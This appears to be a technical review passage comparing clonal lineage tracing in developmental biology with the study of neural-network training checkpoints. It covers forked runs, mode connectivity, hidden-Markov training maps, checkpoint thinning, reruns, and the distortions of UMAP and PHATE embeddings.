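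A clone can link the two samples only if it has cells in both, which is less likely for small clones. If a labelled cell has divided once and each daughter is equally likely to go into either sample, the daughters end up in different samples half the time. With four cells, the clone appears in both samples with probability 7/8.

Small clones also look more specialised than they are. Suppose a clone produces equal numbers of monocytes and neutrophils. If sequencing finds two of its late cells, they will be the same type half the time, and the clone will seem committed to that type. If sequencing finds five, they will all be the same type about 6 percent of the time. In a culture experiment analysed in *CellDestiny*, monocytes and neutrophils shared only 15 percent of their barcodes, which suggested that most progenitors produced one type or the other. The shared barcodes were no more abundant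 than the rest, so missed cells probably do not explain the low overlap.

The clones that do appear in both samples are not a fair selection. Bonham-Carter and Schiebinger (2024), in *Cellular proliferation biases clonal lineage tracing and trajectory inference*, derive the probability that an early cell will end up in such a clone:

P = r₁b [1 − (1 − r₂b)^G].

Here r₁ and r₂ are the fractions of cells sampled at the two times, b is the chance of detecting a cell's barcode, and G is the number of late cells in the clone. Suppose a tissue has equal numbers of two cell types, each early cell belongs to its own clone, and each type A cell leaves one descendant while each type B cell leaves two. If researchers sample half of the cells each time and detect every barcode, P is 0.25 for type A and 0.375 for type B. An estimate based on the clones seen at both times would then put type A at 40 percent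 of the early cells, when the true figure is 50 percent. As the sampled fraction shrinks, the estimated share of type A falls towards one third.

Bonham-Carter and Schiebinger found a similar pattern in a real series of barcoded blood cells. On day 5, progenitors made up about 90 percent of cells in clones seen twice, compared with 50 to 70 percent in the other groupings of the same sample. Faster division by progenitors or a higher death rate among the other clones could explain this, but the experiment measured neither rate. In simulations, the bias lowered the correlation between CoSpar's predicted fates and the true ones by about 0.1 when sampling rates were low.

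Even so, clones seen twice are valuable. When Bonham-Carter and Schiebinger extended LineageOT to use them, the correlation between inferred and true fates rose from about 0.6 to over 0.9 in one simulation where 80 percent of the early cells were captured and identified. The gain shrank steadily as that percentage fell toward the levels typical of real experiments.

### Forked runs

Researchers can test a prediction about a network's future with a **forked run**, in which they copy a checkpoint and continue training each copy, usually with the data in a different order. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) used forks to find when the result of training stops depending on this order.

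They trained an image classifier for k steps, made two copies, and trained both to the end with different data orders and different random changes to the images. They then tested networks on the straight line between the two final sets of weights, W₁ and W₂. If E is the error rate, the height of the **error barrier** is

B = max E(αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂) − [E(W₁) + E(W₂)]/2,

where the maximum is over values of α from 0 to 1. If the two networks have error rates of 8 and 10 percent and the worst network between them has 30 percent, the barrier is 21 percentage points. Frankle and colleagues tested 30 values of α for each pair and averaged the barriers over nine combinations of initial weights and data order. They called a network stable if the average barrier was below 2 points, and said that the two final networks were then *linearly mode connected*.

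| Network | Images | When the network became stable |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST, handwritten digits | Before training |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | Step 1,000 of 63,000 (about 1.5 percent) |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | Step 2,000 of 63,000 (about 3 percent) |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | Epoch 28 (16 percent) |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Epoch 18 (20 percent) |

When Frankle and colleagues forked the four larger networks before any training, error between the final copies rose to the level of random guessing.

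Copies forked later have less time to drift apart, which could have produced the same pattern. To check, the team gave the copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 a full-length training schedule after every fork, and the barriers hardly changed. The ImageNet results depended more on whether the team measured on training or test images. On training images, ResNet-50 became stable later than on test images, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any fork point the team tried.

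A single stability date can also hide differences between examples. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, scored each training image by the distance between the network's predicted probabilities and the correct label, averaged over several networks early in training. With two labels, an image scores 0.14 if the networks give the correct label a probability of 0.9, and 0.71 if they give it 0.5. Paul and colleagues then measured barriers separately on easy images, which have low scores, and hard images, which have high ones. The barrier disappeared much earlier in training for the easy images. A network can therefore be committed to one region for easy images before it is committed for hard ones.

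### Barriers on a flat path

Two forks can also stay apart when no rise in loss separates them. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, attribute this to curvature, which measures how steeply the loss rises when the weights move off the path. They illustrate the idea with two weights and the loss

V(x, y) = ½ g(y) x².

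The loss is zero everywhere along the line x = 0, but the valley around that line is narrower where g is larger. Noise keeps pushing x away from zero, where the loss slopes down towards wider parts of the valley, so y drifts towards them. If x settles much faster than y, the average effect is the same as if the valley floor had height (T/2) ln g(y), where T is the strength of the noise. (The paper omits the factor of one half.) The network is then half as likely to be in a stretch with four times the curvature, even though the loss along the floor is the same.

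To see whether this happens in real networks, Di Carlo and colleagues trained image classifiers from different random seeds and found curved paths of low loss between them. Curvature rose sharply away from the ends of each path. They then placed networks partway along a path and continued training, projecting each update back onto the path. The networks returned to the ends, in one case even though the loss rose on the way. They returned faster with smaller batches or higher learning rates, both of which increase the noise.

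The team also compared sibling networks that shared the first k epochs of training. As k increased, the loss barriers between siblings disappeared before the curvature barriers did. Siblings separated only by a curvature barrier would count as having the same outcome by the test of Frankle and colleagues, but noisy training would still tend to keep them in separate parts of the connected region. The point at which a run's fate is settled therefore depends on which barrier the researcher measures.

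### Comparing clones with forks

Forking a checkpoint gives a much better controlled experiment than tracing a clone. If the checkpoint includes the optimizer state, both copies start from exactly the same state, whereas sister cells have already begun to diverge. Researchers can also fork the same checkpoint a hundred times, keep the data order fixed and change only the learning rate, or change a single weight, none of which is possible with clones. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok et al., 2025) changed a single weight and found that sensitivity to such changes was high early in training and then fell sharply. Forks also don't go missing or multiply at different rates, so they don't have the sampling bias of clones unless researchers discard some of the results.

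However, researchers can infer less about two final networks from a low barrier than about two cells from a shared cell type. Suppose every photograph of a cow in a test set has grass in the background and no other photograph does. One model recognises cows only by their shape and another only by the grass. If each model's output is a weighted sum of these two cues, every model on the line between them also classifies the test set perfectly. The barrier is zero, but the two models will disagree about a cow on a beach. A low barrier shows that the weights lie in one connected region of low error on the images tested. To find out whether two networks learned the same mechanism, researchers have to compare their features or test them on images that contain one cue without the other.

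A high barrier can also mislead, by making equivalent networks look different. If two networks give identical answers but their neurons are in a different order, averaging their weights mixes unrelated neurons and usually ruins the result. This is less of a problem for forks than for separately trained networks, because forks inherit the same order.

### Do matched checkpoints respond alike?

Researchers often compare checkpoints from different runs at the same loss, as if they were at the same stage. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (Truong, 2026) used forks to test whether such checkpoints are interchangeable. If they are, the same change to training should affect them in the same way.

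Truong trained small transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 97. The networks trained on half of the 9,409 possible pairs and were tested on the other half. Truong ran each random seed twice, changing only the strength of weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Truong used five seeds to develop the method and ten new ones for the main experiment.

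Truong matched checkpoints on two quantities, the overall size of the weights and the training loss. Truong recorded both every 100 steps and divided their ranges into thirds, giving a grid of nine boxes. Only steps before a run first reached 95 percent test accuracy counted. For each box, Truong took the step from each run that was closest to the box's centre, so the network's response could not influence the choice. Six boxes had enough runs, with 114 checkpoints in total.

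The first pass had saved only measurements and no checkpoints, so Truong trained every run again from its seed, saved the network at the chosen steps, and confirmed that its weights matched the original exactly. This works only if the software gives identical results each time.

Truong then forked each checkpoint into three pairs. Both members of a pair had the same optimizer state and saw the same batches, but one had its weight decay tripled for 200 steps. The response was the difference between their test losses after 500 steps, on a logarithmic scale. Truong compared how much this response varied between checkpoints in the same box with how much it varied between repeats of the same checkpoint:

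ρ = (variance between checkpoints) / (variance between checkpoints + variance between repeats) = 0.1334 / (0.1334 + 0.0094) = 0.934.

The calculation first removes average differences between boxes and between runs. The pulse's effect on test loss typically varied by a factor of about 2.3 between matched checkpoints, but only about 1.25 between repeats of the same checkpoint. Checkpoints that looked alike therefore showed consistent differences in their responses. The ratio fell to 0.59 after 1,000 steps and 0.53 after 2,000, mainly because the repeats diverged.

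The boxes are wide, so some of these differences could reflect remaining differences in loss or weight size. Truong's next analysis used 15 further measurements of each checkpoint's weights, activations and optimizer state, and removed the part of each measurement that weight size, training loss and test loss could predict. What remained still helped to predict how a checkpoint's response differed from the average for its seed, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.46 on seeds left out of the fitting, so weight size and loss did not capture everything relevant to the response. This analysis is weaker evidence than the main experiment because it included the five development seeds.

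The same measurements were not a reliable way to match checkpoints across runs. Adding them to the matching rule reduced the difference in response between paired checkpoints by 16.1 percent. But when Truong shuffled the informative remainder between seeds, the median reduction was still 12.9 percent, and 30 percent of the shuffles did at least as well as the real data. In a separate check with an artificial signal, the test could reliably detect a signal about eight times as strong as the one measured, so it may have missed a smaller real advantage.

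Measurements that help to predict a checkpoint's response can still be poor for matching checkpoints. Suppose each checkpoint has two measurements and its response depends only on the second. Checkpoint P is at (0, 0), Q is at (1, 2) and R is at (9, 0). P and R respond identically, but Q is closer to P, so matching P to its nearest checkpoint wrongly pairs it with Q.

In the blood study, separated sister cells shared fates more reliably than their gene activity predicted. Similarly, in Truong's experiment, copies of one checkpoint responded more alike than checkpoints matched on size and loss. In both cases, relatives shared a relevant part of their state that the measurements had left out. Any method that treats similar measurements as the same state, including chained optimal transport and the comparison of runs at equal loss, can miss such unmeasured differences.

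The evidence from networks is still narrow, since it comes from one small architecture, one task and one kind of change to training. Networks trained on this task often memorise the examples long before they suddenly learn the general rule, so loss may be an unusually poor guide to their stage. But the missing part of a network's state is easier to look for than a cell's, because a complete checkpoint contains all of it. A researcher could, for example, reset the optimizer's running averages in two matched checkpoints and see whether their responses become more alike.

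## What can be inferred about training between saved checkpoints?

Forked runs show where training could go from a checkpoint. Someone studying a finished run instead needs to work out the path it took, and the saved checkpoints are only some of the points on that path.

### Net displacement and path length

The difference between two checkpoints doesn't show any back-and-forth movement between them. Suppose a weight starts at 0 and four updates move it to 3, 1, 4 and 1, so it travels 11 units and ends 1 unit from its start. If checkpoints are saved after every second update, the saved values are 0, 1 and 1, and the weight seems to have moved once and then stopped.

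Wang and colleagues use "movement directedness" for the ratio of net displacement to path length, which is 1/11 here. Over a longer interval, the ratio depends on how closely the updates align. If 1,000 updates of equal length point in unrelated directions, the network ends about 32 update lengths (√1,000) from its start, so the ratio is about 3 percent. If each update also has a tenth of its length in one constant direction, those components add up to 100 update lengths and the ratio rises to about 10 percent. The trend then contributes more to the displacement than the noise does, as in the earlier example of noisy gradients, so two checkpoints can record the trend well but the movement around it very poorly.

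The saving schedule can also change how sudden an event looks. Suppose a program saves checkpoints at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. A skill that develops steadily between steps 100 and 2,100 appears in five checkpoints, with accuracies of about 1, 8, 21, 46 and 97 percent. Another skill develops 25 times as slowly, between steps 70,000 and 120,000. Its accuracy is 0 percent in the checkpoint at step 65,536 and 100 percent in the next, at step 131,072, so the slower change looks like a jump.

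The Pythia series mostly avoids this by saving every 1,000 steps after the first 1,000, but plotting the checkpoints on a logarithmic axis reintroduces it. There, a change that lasts from step 5,000 to step 15,000 appears more than 11 times as wide as one that lasts from step 100,000 to step 110,000.

Frequent checkpoints also help only if researchers test them. To limit costs, van der Wal and colleagues measured accuracy at steps 1,000, 3,000 and 13,000, and then every 10,000 steps. They report that agreement between seeds settles around step 10,000, but because they tested no checkpoints between steps 3,000 and 13,000, it could have settled at any point in that interval.

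### Training maps

A training map reduces a series of checkpoints to a few stages. The method comes from Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*. For each checkpoint, they compute 14 statistics of the weights, such as their average size, variance and sparsity, and rescale each statistic to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They then fit a **hidden Markov model**, which assumes that a run is always in one of K unobserved states:

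P(s_t = k | s_{t−1} = j) = A_jk, and z_t ~ N(μ_k, Σ_k) when s_t = k.

Here s_t is the state at checkpoint t and z_t is the list of statistics. A_jk is the probability of moving from state j to state k by the next checkpoint, and state k has typical statistics μ_k and covariance Σ_k. The software alternates between estimating each checkpoint's state and improving the parameters. On the map, each state is a point, and each arrow is a transition that at least one run made.

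Hu and colleagues trained 40 small transformers to add numbers modulo 113. The runs took several routes through the map of states, and those that took the shortest route learned fastest. The share of a run's checkpoints in each state accounted for 98 percent of the variation in learning time, though this was calculated after the fact and was not a forecast. In contrast, 40 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 labels, all went through the same sequence of states.

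The forks came from the training setup more than from the task. Removing two components that stabilize the image classifier caused its map to split. Runs that took the faster branch reached the target accuracy in about 3,500 steps, while those that entered the other state took about 7,300. With a similar component restored and smaller batches, the addition network learned about 30 times faster and its map became a line.

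Van der Wal and colleagues applied the method to their 50 language model runs, using five states for every model size. Almost all the maps were lines. The table gives the average step of each transition, excluding two unusual runs at the largest size.

| Model size | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 5,000 | 38,000 | 72,000 | 108,000 |
| 31 million | 7,000 | 42,000 | 69,000 | 104,000 |
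| 70 million | 6,000 | 28,000 | 58,000 | 94,000 |
| 160 million | 2,000 | 18,000 | 61,000 | 100,000 |
| 410 million | 18,000 | 35,000 | 73,000 | 114,000 |

At the four smaller model sizes, the dates varied between seeds by at most about 3,500 steps (one standard deviation). At 410 million weights, the first three dates varied by more than 20,000 steps.

The two unusual runs were seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million parameters, which also had loss spikes. Both entered the third state early, never reached the fourth in the normal way, and later fell back to an earlier state. Their maps diverged from those of the other runs well before their accuracy did.

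This did not work as an early warning. To predict final accuracy reliably from the time spent in each state, van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps. With complete runs, the prediction accounted for 99 percent of the variation in final accuracy at 410 million parameters, mostly because it separated the two failed runs from the rest. It accounted for 3 to 75 percent at the smaller sizes, but random numbers would account for about 44 percent on average, given only ten runs and five state counts that always add up to 154.

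### Stages that depend on the method

A hidden Markov model divides a run into stages even if the weights change smoothly. If one statistic rose steadily from 0 to 10, a model with five states would probably cut the rise into five pieces of similar length. The 14-million-weight runs look much like this, with final four stages of about 33,000, 34,000, 36,000 and 35,000 steps. Boundaries that fall at similar steps across seeds show that the runs change at similar rates, but not that anything special happens at the boundaries. Researchers could check by also fitting models with four and six states, because a real boundary should stay in the same place when the number of states changes.

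Hu and colleagues choose the number of states with the Bayesian information criterion, which favors a close fit but penalizes each parameter. The number depends heavily on what they measure: they found 3 to 6 states, depending on the task, when they used all 14 statistics, but 5 to 15 when they used only the overall size of the weights. The penalty probably explains part of this difference, because each extra state needs 119 parameters to describe the means and covariances of 14 statistics, but only two for a single statistic. Using fewer statistics may therefore lead a researcher to find more stages.

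A fork may also appear in one statistic but not in another. In five runs of the language model BERT, the average weight at first rose in some runs and fell in others, although all five ended near the same average. The map split into two branches, while the loss fell at about the same rate in every run. Nobody has shown that these branches lead to different behaviour.

The saving schedule also affects the maps, because the model measures the time spent in a state in checkpoints, not training steps. The 11 Pythia checkpoints before step 1,000 therefore count as much as 11 checkpoints from later in the run, which cover 11,000 steps.

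Methods that look for a single turning point have similar problems. In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) trained a language model on 100 million words and saved it at irregular intervals between steps 100 and 30,800, most often near the start. They tested it on 67 kinds of sentence pairs, where each pair had one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence, and used two methods to estimate the step at which the model began to treat the two sentences differently. For pairs about causative verbs, one method gave step 30,000 and the other step 8,200. For one kind of question, the two estimates were steps 350 and 9,750.

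The first date in each pair comes from a method that picks the checkpoint with the largest difference between the average after it and the average before it. One unusual checkpoint near either end of a series can decide the result. Suppose the values at eight checkpoints are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2. The obvious change comes after the fourth, where the average rises from 0 to 1.25. But the method picks the seventh, because the average rises more there, from 0.43 to 2. The standard remedy gives less weight to splits that leave few checkpoints on one side, and in this example it selects the fourth checkpoint.

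Manna and colleagues conclude that the model's main grammatical preferences form by about step 6,000. The second method's dates fit this conclusion, but the method returned only five different dates for the kinds of pair that the model eventually got right, so some of the dates' agreement may come from the search itself. The team also defined "early" as the first 30 percent of checkpoints, which covers much less than 30 percent of training because the program saved checkpoints more often at the start.

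### Thinning a dense series

A researcher with a densely saved run can delete most of the checkpoints and see which conclusions still hold. Honarvar (2026) did this in *Mode Dynamics* with five small transformers that learned to recall which symbol had followed an earlier one. Each model was trained for 100,000 steps, with a checkpoint saved every 100 steps.

Honarvar describes the displacement v_t between neighbouring checkpoints as a sum of **modes**, directions in which many weights move together in fixed proportions:

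v_t = Σ a_{k,t} u_k.

The direction u_k stays the same for the whole run, and the amount a_{k,t} changes from one interval to the next. Honarvar then ranks the modes by how much they change the network's outputs.

By a measure based on squared contributions, an average of 3.0 modes accounted for 90 percent of the total effect when checkpoints were 100 steps apart, and 2.0 when they were 1,000 steps apart. At both spacings, the five leading modes reproduced nearly all of the combined change in outputs.

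The modes themselves were less stable. Honarvar compared the space spanned by the five leading modes at each spacing with that at 100 steps, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. The overlap was 0.85 at 200 steps, 0.74 at 500 and 0.53 at 1,000. Even 0.53 is well above chance, because in similar runs all the displacements together spanned only about 50 dimensions, within which two random five-dimensional spaces would overlap by about 0.1. Thinning the checkpoints therefore affected the conclusion that a few directions matter much less than it affected which directions were identified.

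Each training step for these networks used all the training examples, so there was no noise from changing batches. In an ordinary run, with changing batches, deleting checkpoints would hide more back-and-forth movement. Even the densest series here included only one step in a hundred.

Honarvar also analysed 51 checkpoints of Pythia-70M, with later gaps of 3,000 or 4,000 steps, by moving the weights in a straight line from each checkpoint to the next. If J measures how the outputs f respond to small changes in the weights, the total change along the line is

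f(θ₁) − f(θ₀) = ∫₀¹ J(θ₀ + cΔθ) Δθ dc, where Δθ = θ₁ − θ₀.

Any other path between the same two checkpoints gives the same total, just as two hikers who take different routes between the same camps gain the same height. An accurate total is therefore not evidence that training followed the line, and Honarvar stresses that the points along it are not recovered checkpoints. But how much of the change is attributed to particular modes can depend on the path.

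The order of two events can be easier to establish than their exact dates. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, trained networks of six sizes on eight tasks, including copying, sorting and multiplication. Billa tracked how many dimensions the activations effectively use:

RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of the i-th singular value in their sum. Ten equal singular values give 10, and two equal ones with the rest at zero give 2. In every network this number fell sharply within the first 1,000 steps and then recovered.

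Billa calculated the measure at 206 checkpoints for some network sizes and as few as 76 for another, and estimates that the coarser series could misplace the minimum by a few hundred steps. The order of events did not change. At medium difficulty, every network reached the minimum before it learned addition, modular arithmetic or multiplication. The networks learned these tasks between steps 2,600 and 6,900, and the gaps between the minimum and learning are much longer than the error. For easy tasks, which some networks learned within a few hundred steps, the same error could reverse the order. The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of having fewer checkpoints, because the number of checkpoints varied with network size.

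The definition of learning affected the result more than the checkpoint spacing did. Billa counts a task as learned when accuracy reaches 50 percent and stays there for three checkpoints in a row. Learning can also be defined as the point when the average log-probability of the correct answer has moved halfway from its initial to its final value. That point comes much earlier, when accuracy is still at most about 15 percent. By that definition, the minimum came before learning in only 22 percent of the hard cases at 85 million weights, compared with 89 percent under the accuracy rule.

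The accuracy rule depends on the checkpoint schedule. Billa saved a checkpoint every 100 steps at first and every 2,000 steps after step 50,000, so three checkpoints in a row cover 200 steps early in training and 4,000 steps late in training.

### Predicting later checkpoints

If a network's recent movement predicted its next movement, researchers could extend a series beyond its last checkpoint or fill a gap using checkpoints from only one side of it. In August 2026, Wang and colleagues tested for this predictability in two kinds of training. In 30 runs on CIFAR-10, image classifiers saw the same images for 50 epochs and saved a checkpoint once per epoch. They also tested the Pythia models, which mostly see new text during training.

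At each test point, the team compared the weights' latest displacement with their total displacement over the next five intervals. The simplest score is the fraction of weights that move in the same direction both times, where guessing would give 0.5. Across the image runs, this score had a rank correlation of 0.978 with the directedness of movement.

Biases and normalization parameters, which make up a small part of a network, were more predictable than the large weight matrices in 29 of 32 runs. In Pythia-70M, the score for the matrices soon fell below 0.5 and stayed there, so a weight that had just risen was more likely to fall next than to rise again. Fluctuation around a stable value would have this effect. If three readings of a weight are independent draws from one distribution, the weight moves in the same direction twice only when the second reading lies between the other two, which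 happens a third of the time. Wang and colleagues mention this return to an average as a possible explanation but do not test it.

They also tried three forecasts. One repeats the latest displacement, another extends a linear trend for each weight, and the third, dynamic mode decomposition, fits a linear rule that turns each displacement into the next. The third was best at identifying weights that would keep moving in the same direction. Among the image classifiers, its typical improvement in the sign score was largest, at about 0.12, in parts of the network where the score was already between 0.6 and 0.7.

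If a fraction F of the later displacement's length lies outside the directions spanned by the last five displacements, any forecast that combines those five can have a cosine of at most √(1 − F²) with the actual displacement. For typical groups of attention weights in Pythia-70M, F was about 0.996 around step 20,000. Even the best such forecast would be nearly perpendicular to the actual displacement, with a cosine of about 0.09. About 6 percent of groups in the large matrices were much more predictable, but most did not stay that way for long.

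In this study, the number of attention groups in Pythia-70M that were unusually predictable, compared with groups of randomly mixed weights, fell from 51 to 3 between steps 19,000 and 20,000. The drop happened because the random groups became more predictable, although it looks like a sudden stage in training. F for the attention groups hardly changed. About 1 percent of the weights had large movements that were coordinated across the network, and random groups that included these weights became predictable too.

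Wang and colleagues also found a faulty file in the Pythia-1B series. The checkpoint labelled step 116,000 appears to come from a different run, while those at 115,000 and 117,000 closely resemble each other. An analyst who trusted the file would conclude that the network changed drastically and then changed back within 2,000 steps. Checking whether an abrupt change is limited to one checkpoint is an easy precaution.

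### Training through the gap again

The most direct way to learn what happened in a gap between checkpoints is to repeat that part of the run and save more often. A researcher can restart from the original seed or, if one exists, from a full checkpoint saved just before the gap.

If a rerun from the checkpoint at step 5,000 exactly reproduces the weights saved at step 6,000, the new checkpoints in between almost certainly match the original run. Honarvar reproduced every recorded loss and checkpoint for a network of 13,472 weights, and Truong's reruns of small transformers also matched. In larger runs, rounding differences between machines can add up until the weights no longer match. The rerun is then a fork, which can still show how long a change usually takes, especially if several forks agree, but not the exact step at which it happened in the original.

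Reruns can also test causes. A researcher could restart either of the two failed 410-million-weight runs shortly before a loss spike and change only the batches. If the spike disappeared, the original batches were part of the cause. If it returned with many different batches, the state of the network would be the more likely explanation.

The computation needed to fill a gap by rerunning training depends on where the gap is. For a Pythia model, training from the seed to step 6,000 takes about 4 percent of the original computation, and training to step 120,000 takes 84 percent. Starting from a full checkpoint at step 119,000, reaching step 120,000 takes less than 1 percent.

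Storage limits how much of a rerun anyone can keep. Honarvar's 101 checkpoints of Pythia-70M fill about 28.5 gigabytes, so saving the weights at all 143,000 steps would take about 40 terabytes. Saving Adam's two running averages as well would triple that. Saving the weights at every step between 5,000 and 6,000 would take only about 280 gigabytes. Some questions don't require saved weights. To measure path length, for example, the program can add up the update sizes during training and keep only the total.

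Analysing checkpoints can take more computing time than producing them. Billa used about 10 GPU-hours to train most of the networks and about 146 to train small classifiers to read answers from the networks' activations. Billa estimates that 30 GPU-hours would have been enough for the analysis if it had covered only checkpoints from around the time the networks learned each task.

An exact rerun requires the data order. The program that trained the Pythia models shuffles whole documents and then packs them into fixed-length sequences, so changing the seed changes the sequences themselves as well as their order. Van der Wal and colleagues therefore released the shuffled data for every seed. If a developer publishes only the documents, researchers can train a similar network but can't recreate the original run between checkpoints. If the documents are also private, researchers have only the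 saved checkpoints to work from.

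## What do low-dimensional pictures of development show, and what do they distort?

Researchers usually plot their cells or checkpoints before modeling them. A two-dimensional embedding has to discard most of the information in the data, so the patterns a reader can trust depend on what the method preserves.

### What PCA, UMAP and PHATE keep

**Principal component analysis (PCA)** finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. A plot of the first two components leaves out the rest, so it can shorten the distance between two points but never lengthen it. For example, the points (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 5) are 5.2 units apart, but only 1.4 units apart in a plot that leaves out the third axis. Points far apart in a PCA plot are therefore far apart in the data, but points close together in the plot may not be.

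**UMAP** links each point to a chosen number of nearest neighbours, often between 15 and 50, then arranges the points so that linked ones are close and others are farther apart. It scales distances by the local spacing. If the nearest neighbours are 1 unit away in a crowded region and 10 units away in a sparse one, their links have about the same strength, and the two regions look about equally dense. An older method, t-SNE, gives similar pictures.

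**PHATE** compares points by random walks, as diffusion pseudotime does. If Pᵗ(i, ·) is the list of probabilities that a walk from point i ends at each other point after t steps, then the distance between i and j is

D(i, j) = ‖log Pᵗ(i, ·) − log Pᵗ(j, ·)‖.

PHATE arranges the points so that distances on the page match D as closely as possible. Because of the logarithm, probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.00001 differ as much as 0.1 and 0.01 do, so rare long walks also affect the picture. This helps keep distant parts of the data in the right arrangement.

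Biologists use t-SNE and UMAP to study development because cells at successive stages may form a continuous band with visible branches, and the user doesn't have to specify the number of branches in advance. *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* attributes the popularity of the two methods to the way they pull similar cells together and push different types apart. However, they distort distances across the whole sample, which PCA preserves better.

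### The dispute over UMAP

Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours on UMAP and t-SNE plots with its 30 nearest neighbours in the gene expression data. On average, the two lists shared fewer than 14 cells.

Low-dimensional pictures also distort distances. Four points can't all be equally far apart on a flat page. The best arrangement is a square, whose diagonals are 41 percent longer than its sides. In data from mouse embryos, Chari and Pachter found more than 2.5 million groups of three to eight cells in which every cell was about equally far from the others. Some groups were tightly packed and others widely spaced, but on the UMAP plot both kinds were scattered in the same way. Chari and Pachter also cite a theorem to argue that preserving all distances among 10,000 cells to within 20 percent would take at least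 1,842 dimensions. That figure is for the worst case, since cells that lie on a flat sheet need only two.

False gaps are a particular problem for studies of development because a reader could mistake one for a missing stage or a separate origin. Chari and Pachter applied UMAP to points on a rolled-up sheet, which has no gaps, and at some settings the plot split it into separate pieces. In the embryo data, some common settings placed progenitors far from the cells they give rise to. RNA velocity arrows drawn on these maps are distorted too.

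The density of points in a plot can also mislead. Sankaran, Zhang and Meilă (2026), in *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings*, simulated two round clusters of 500 points, one with a standard deviation of 10 and the other of 1. UMAP drew them with similar sizes and densities, so the same distance on the page stood for about ten times as much real distance in the first cluster as in the second. Their software draws an ellipse at each point to show how the map has stretched its surroundings, and flags neighbourhoods that the map has broken apart.

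Chari and Pachter trained a network to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant, to argue that the plots are arbitrary. The elephant preserved distances between and within cell types about as well as UMAP did. Lause, Berens and Kobak reproduced this result in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room* (2024), but objected that it tested only distances. They instead measured how often a cell's neighbours on the plot belong to its own type, and found rates above 90 percent for UMAP and t-SNE and below 62 percent for the elephant and PCA. UMAP and t-SNE also kept more than 15 percent of each cell's ten nearest neighbours, compared with less than 5 percent for the other two, though no method reached 40 percent. The published cell types came from clustering the data, which could have favoured methods that show clusters. The team therefore repeated the test on simulated cells with known types,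 and reached the same conclusion.

Lause and colleagues agree that the plots distort distances and advise against using them for quantitative analysis. They defend the plots as a way to form hypotheses that researchers then test in the full data. Their evidence is strongest for hypotheses about cell types. In development, researchers often want to know whether a band of cells between two types is a real path, and checking whether neighbours share a type gives little evidence about that.

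### Hidden units during training

Gigante, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing the PHATE of Neural Networks*, adapted PHATE to training. In their method, M-PHATE, each point is one hidden unit (a neuron between the input and the output) at one epoch, or pass through the training data. The list T(τ, i) contains the activations of unit i on a fixed set of inputs at epoch τ, rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Two **kernels**, formulas that turn a distance into a link strength between 0 and 1, connect the points:

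- different units i and j, same epoch: exp(−(‖T(τ, i) − T(τ, j)‖ / σ)^α)
- same unit, different epochs τ and υ: exp(−‖T(τ, i) − T(υ, i)‖² / ε²).

All other pairs have strength 0. PHATE then runs its random walk along these links.

In the first kernel, σ is the distance from unit i to one of its near neighbours at that epoch, so it is smaller where units are crowded, and α controls how sharply the link weakens with distance. In the second, ε is the same for every unit and epoch. If ε is 2, a unit whose activations have moved by 1 has a link of strength 0.78 to its earlier state, but if they have moved by 4, the strength is only 0.02. Rapid change therefore appears as a long jump in the picture. Biologists can't build the second kernel from ordinary snapshots, because no cell appears in two samples.

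Gigante and colleagues tested M-PHATE on a digit classifier with three layers of 64 units. Within an epoch, M-PHATE kept 26 percent of each unit's ten nearest neighbours, compared with 5 to 9 percent for standard methods without the two kernels. When they compared each unit only with itself at other epochs, M-PHATE kept 95 percent of the neighbours, so the path it shows for a single unit is much more reliable than its grouping of different units.

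Across eight networks, those with more spread-out units on the map had a smaller gap between training and test loss (rank correlation −0.98). The relationship was almost as strong when the map used only training data, so researchers might be able to use the spread to detect memorisation without a test set. But eight networks is a small sample, and researchers could also compare the units' activations without a map.

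Another result, on networks that learned several tasks in turn, is weaker. The team compared how units grouped together on the map before and after each change of task. They reported that the groupings changed more in networks with higher final loss, with a correlation of magnitude 0.94 across nine combinations of training method and setting. Most of this correlation comes from the three combinations in the hardest setting, and the other six show almost no relationship.

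*Multiway Multislice PHATE* (Xie, Kohler-Voinov and colleagues, 2024; final version 2026) extended the method to recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a sequence one time step at a time and updates an internal state, so each unit has a different activation at every step. In MM-PHATE, each point represents one unit at one time step and one epoch. The first kernel links different units at the same time step and epoch, and the second links a unit to itself at all other time steps and epochs.

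The team first tested MM-PHATE on a simulated system with a known change. Six units settled to a point in early epochs and onto a growing circle in later ones, while four control units never made this change. MM-PHATE showed the circular motion as one shared loop, whereas PCA, t-SNE and UMAP mainly showed the circle's growth.

They then trained a network with 20 units to identify the direction of a monkey's reach from its brain activity. MM-PHATE kept 62 percent of each unit's five nearest neighbours at the same step and epoch, compared with 44 percent for t-SNE and 29 percent for UMAP. With only 19 other units, a random arrangement would keep about 26 percent, so UMAP barely did better than chance.

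Between epochs 30 and 50, the units on the MM-PHATE map moved closer together at early time steps and farther apart at late ones. To interpret this, Xie and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the reach direction from the network's state at each time step. They also hid parts of the sequence from the network and estimated how much information about the direction each state contained. Later states became more informative, which fitted the map. After about epoch 90, however, the early states kept spreading out without becoming more informative. The map helped to locate a change during training, but the conclusion about information comes from the other measurements.

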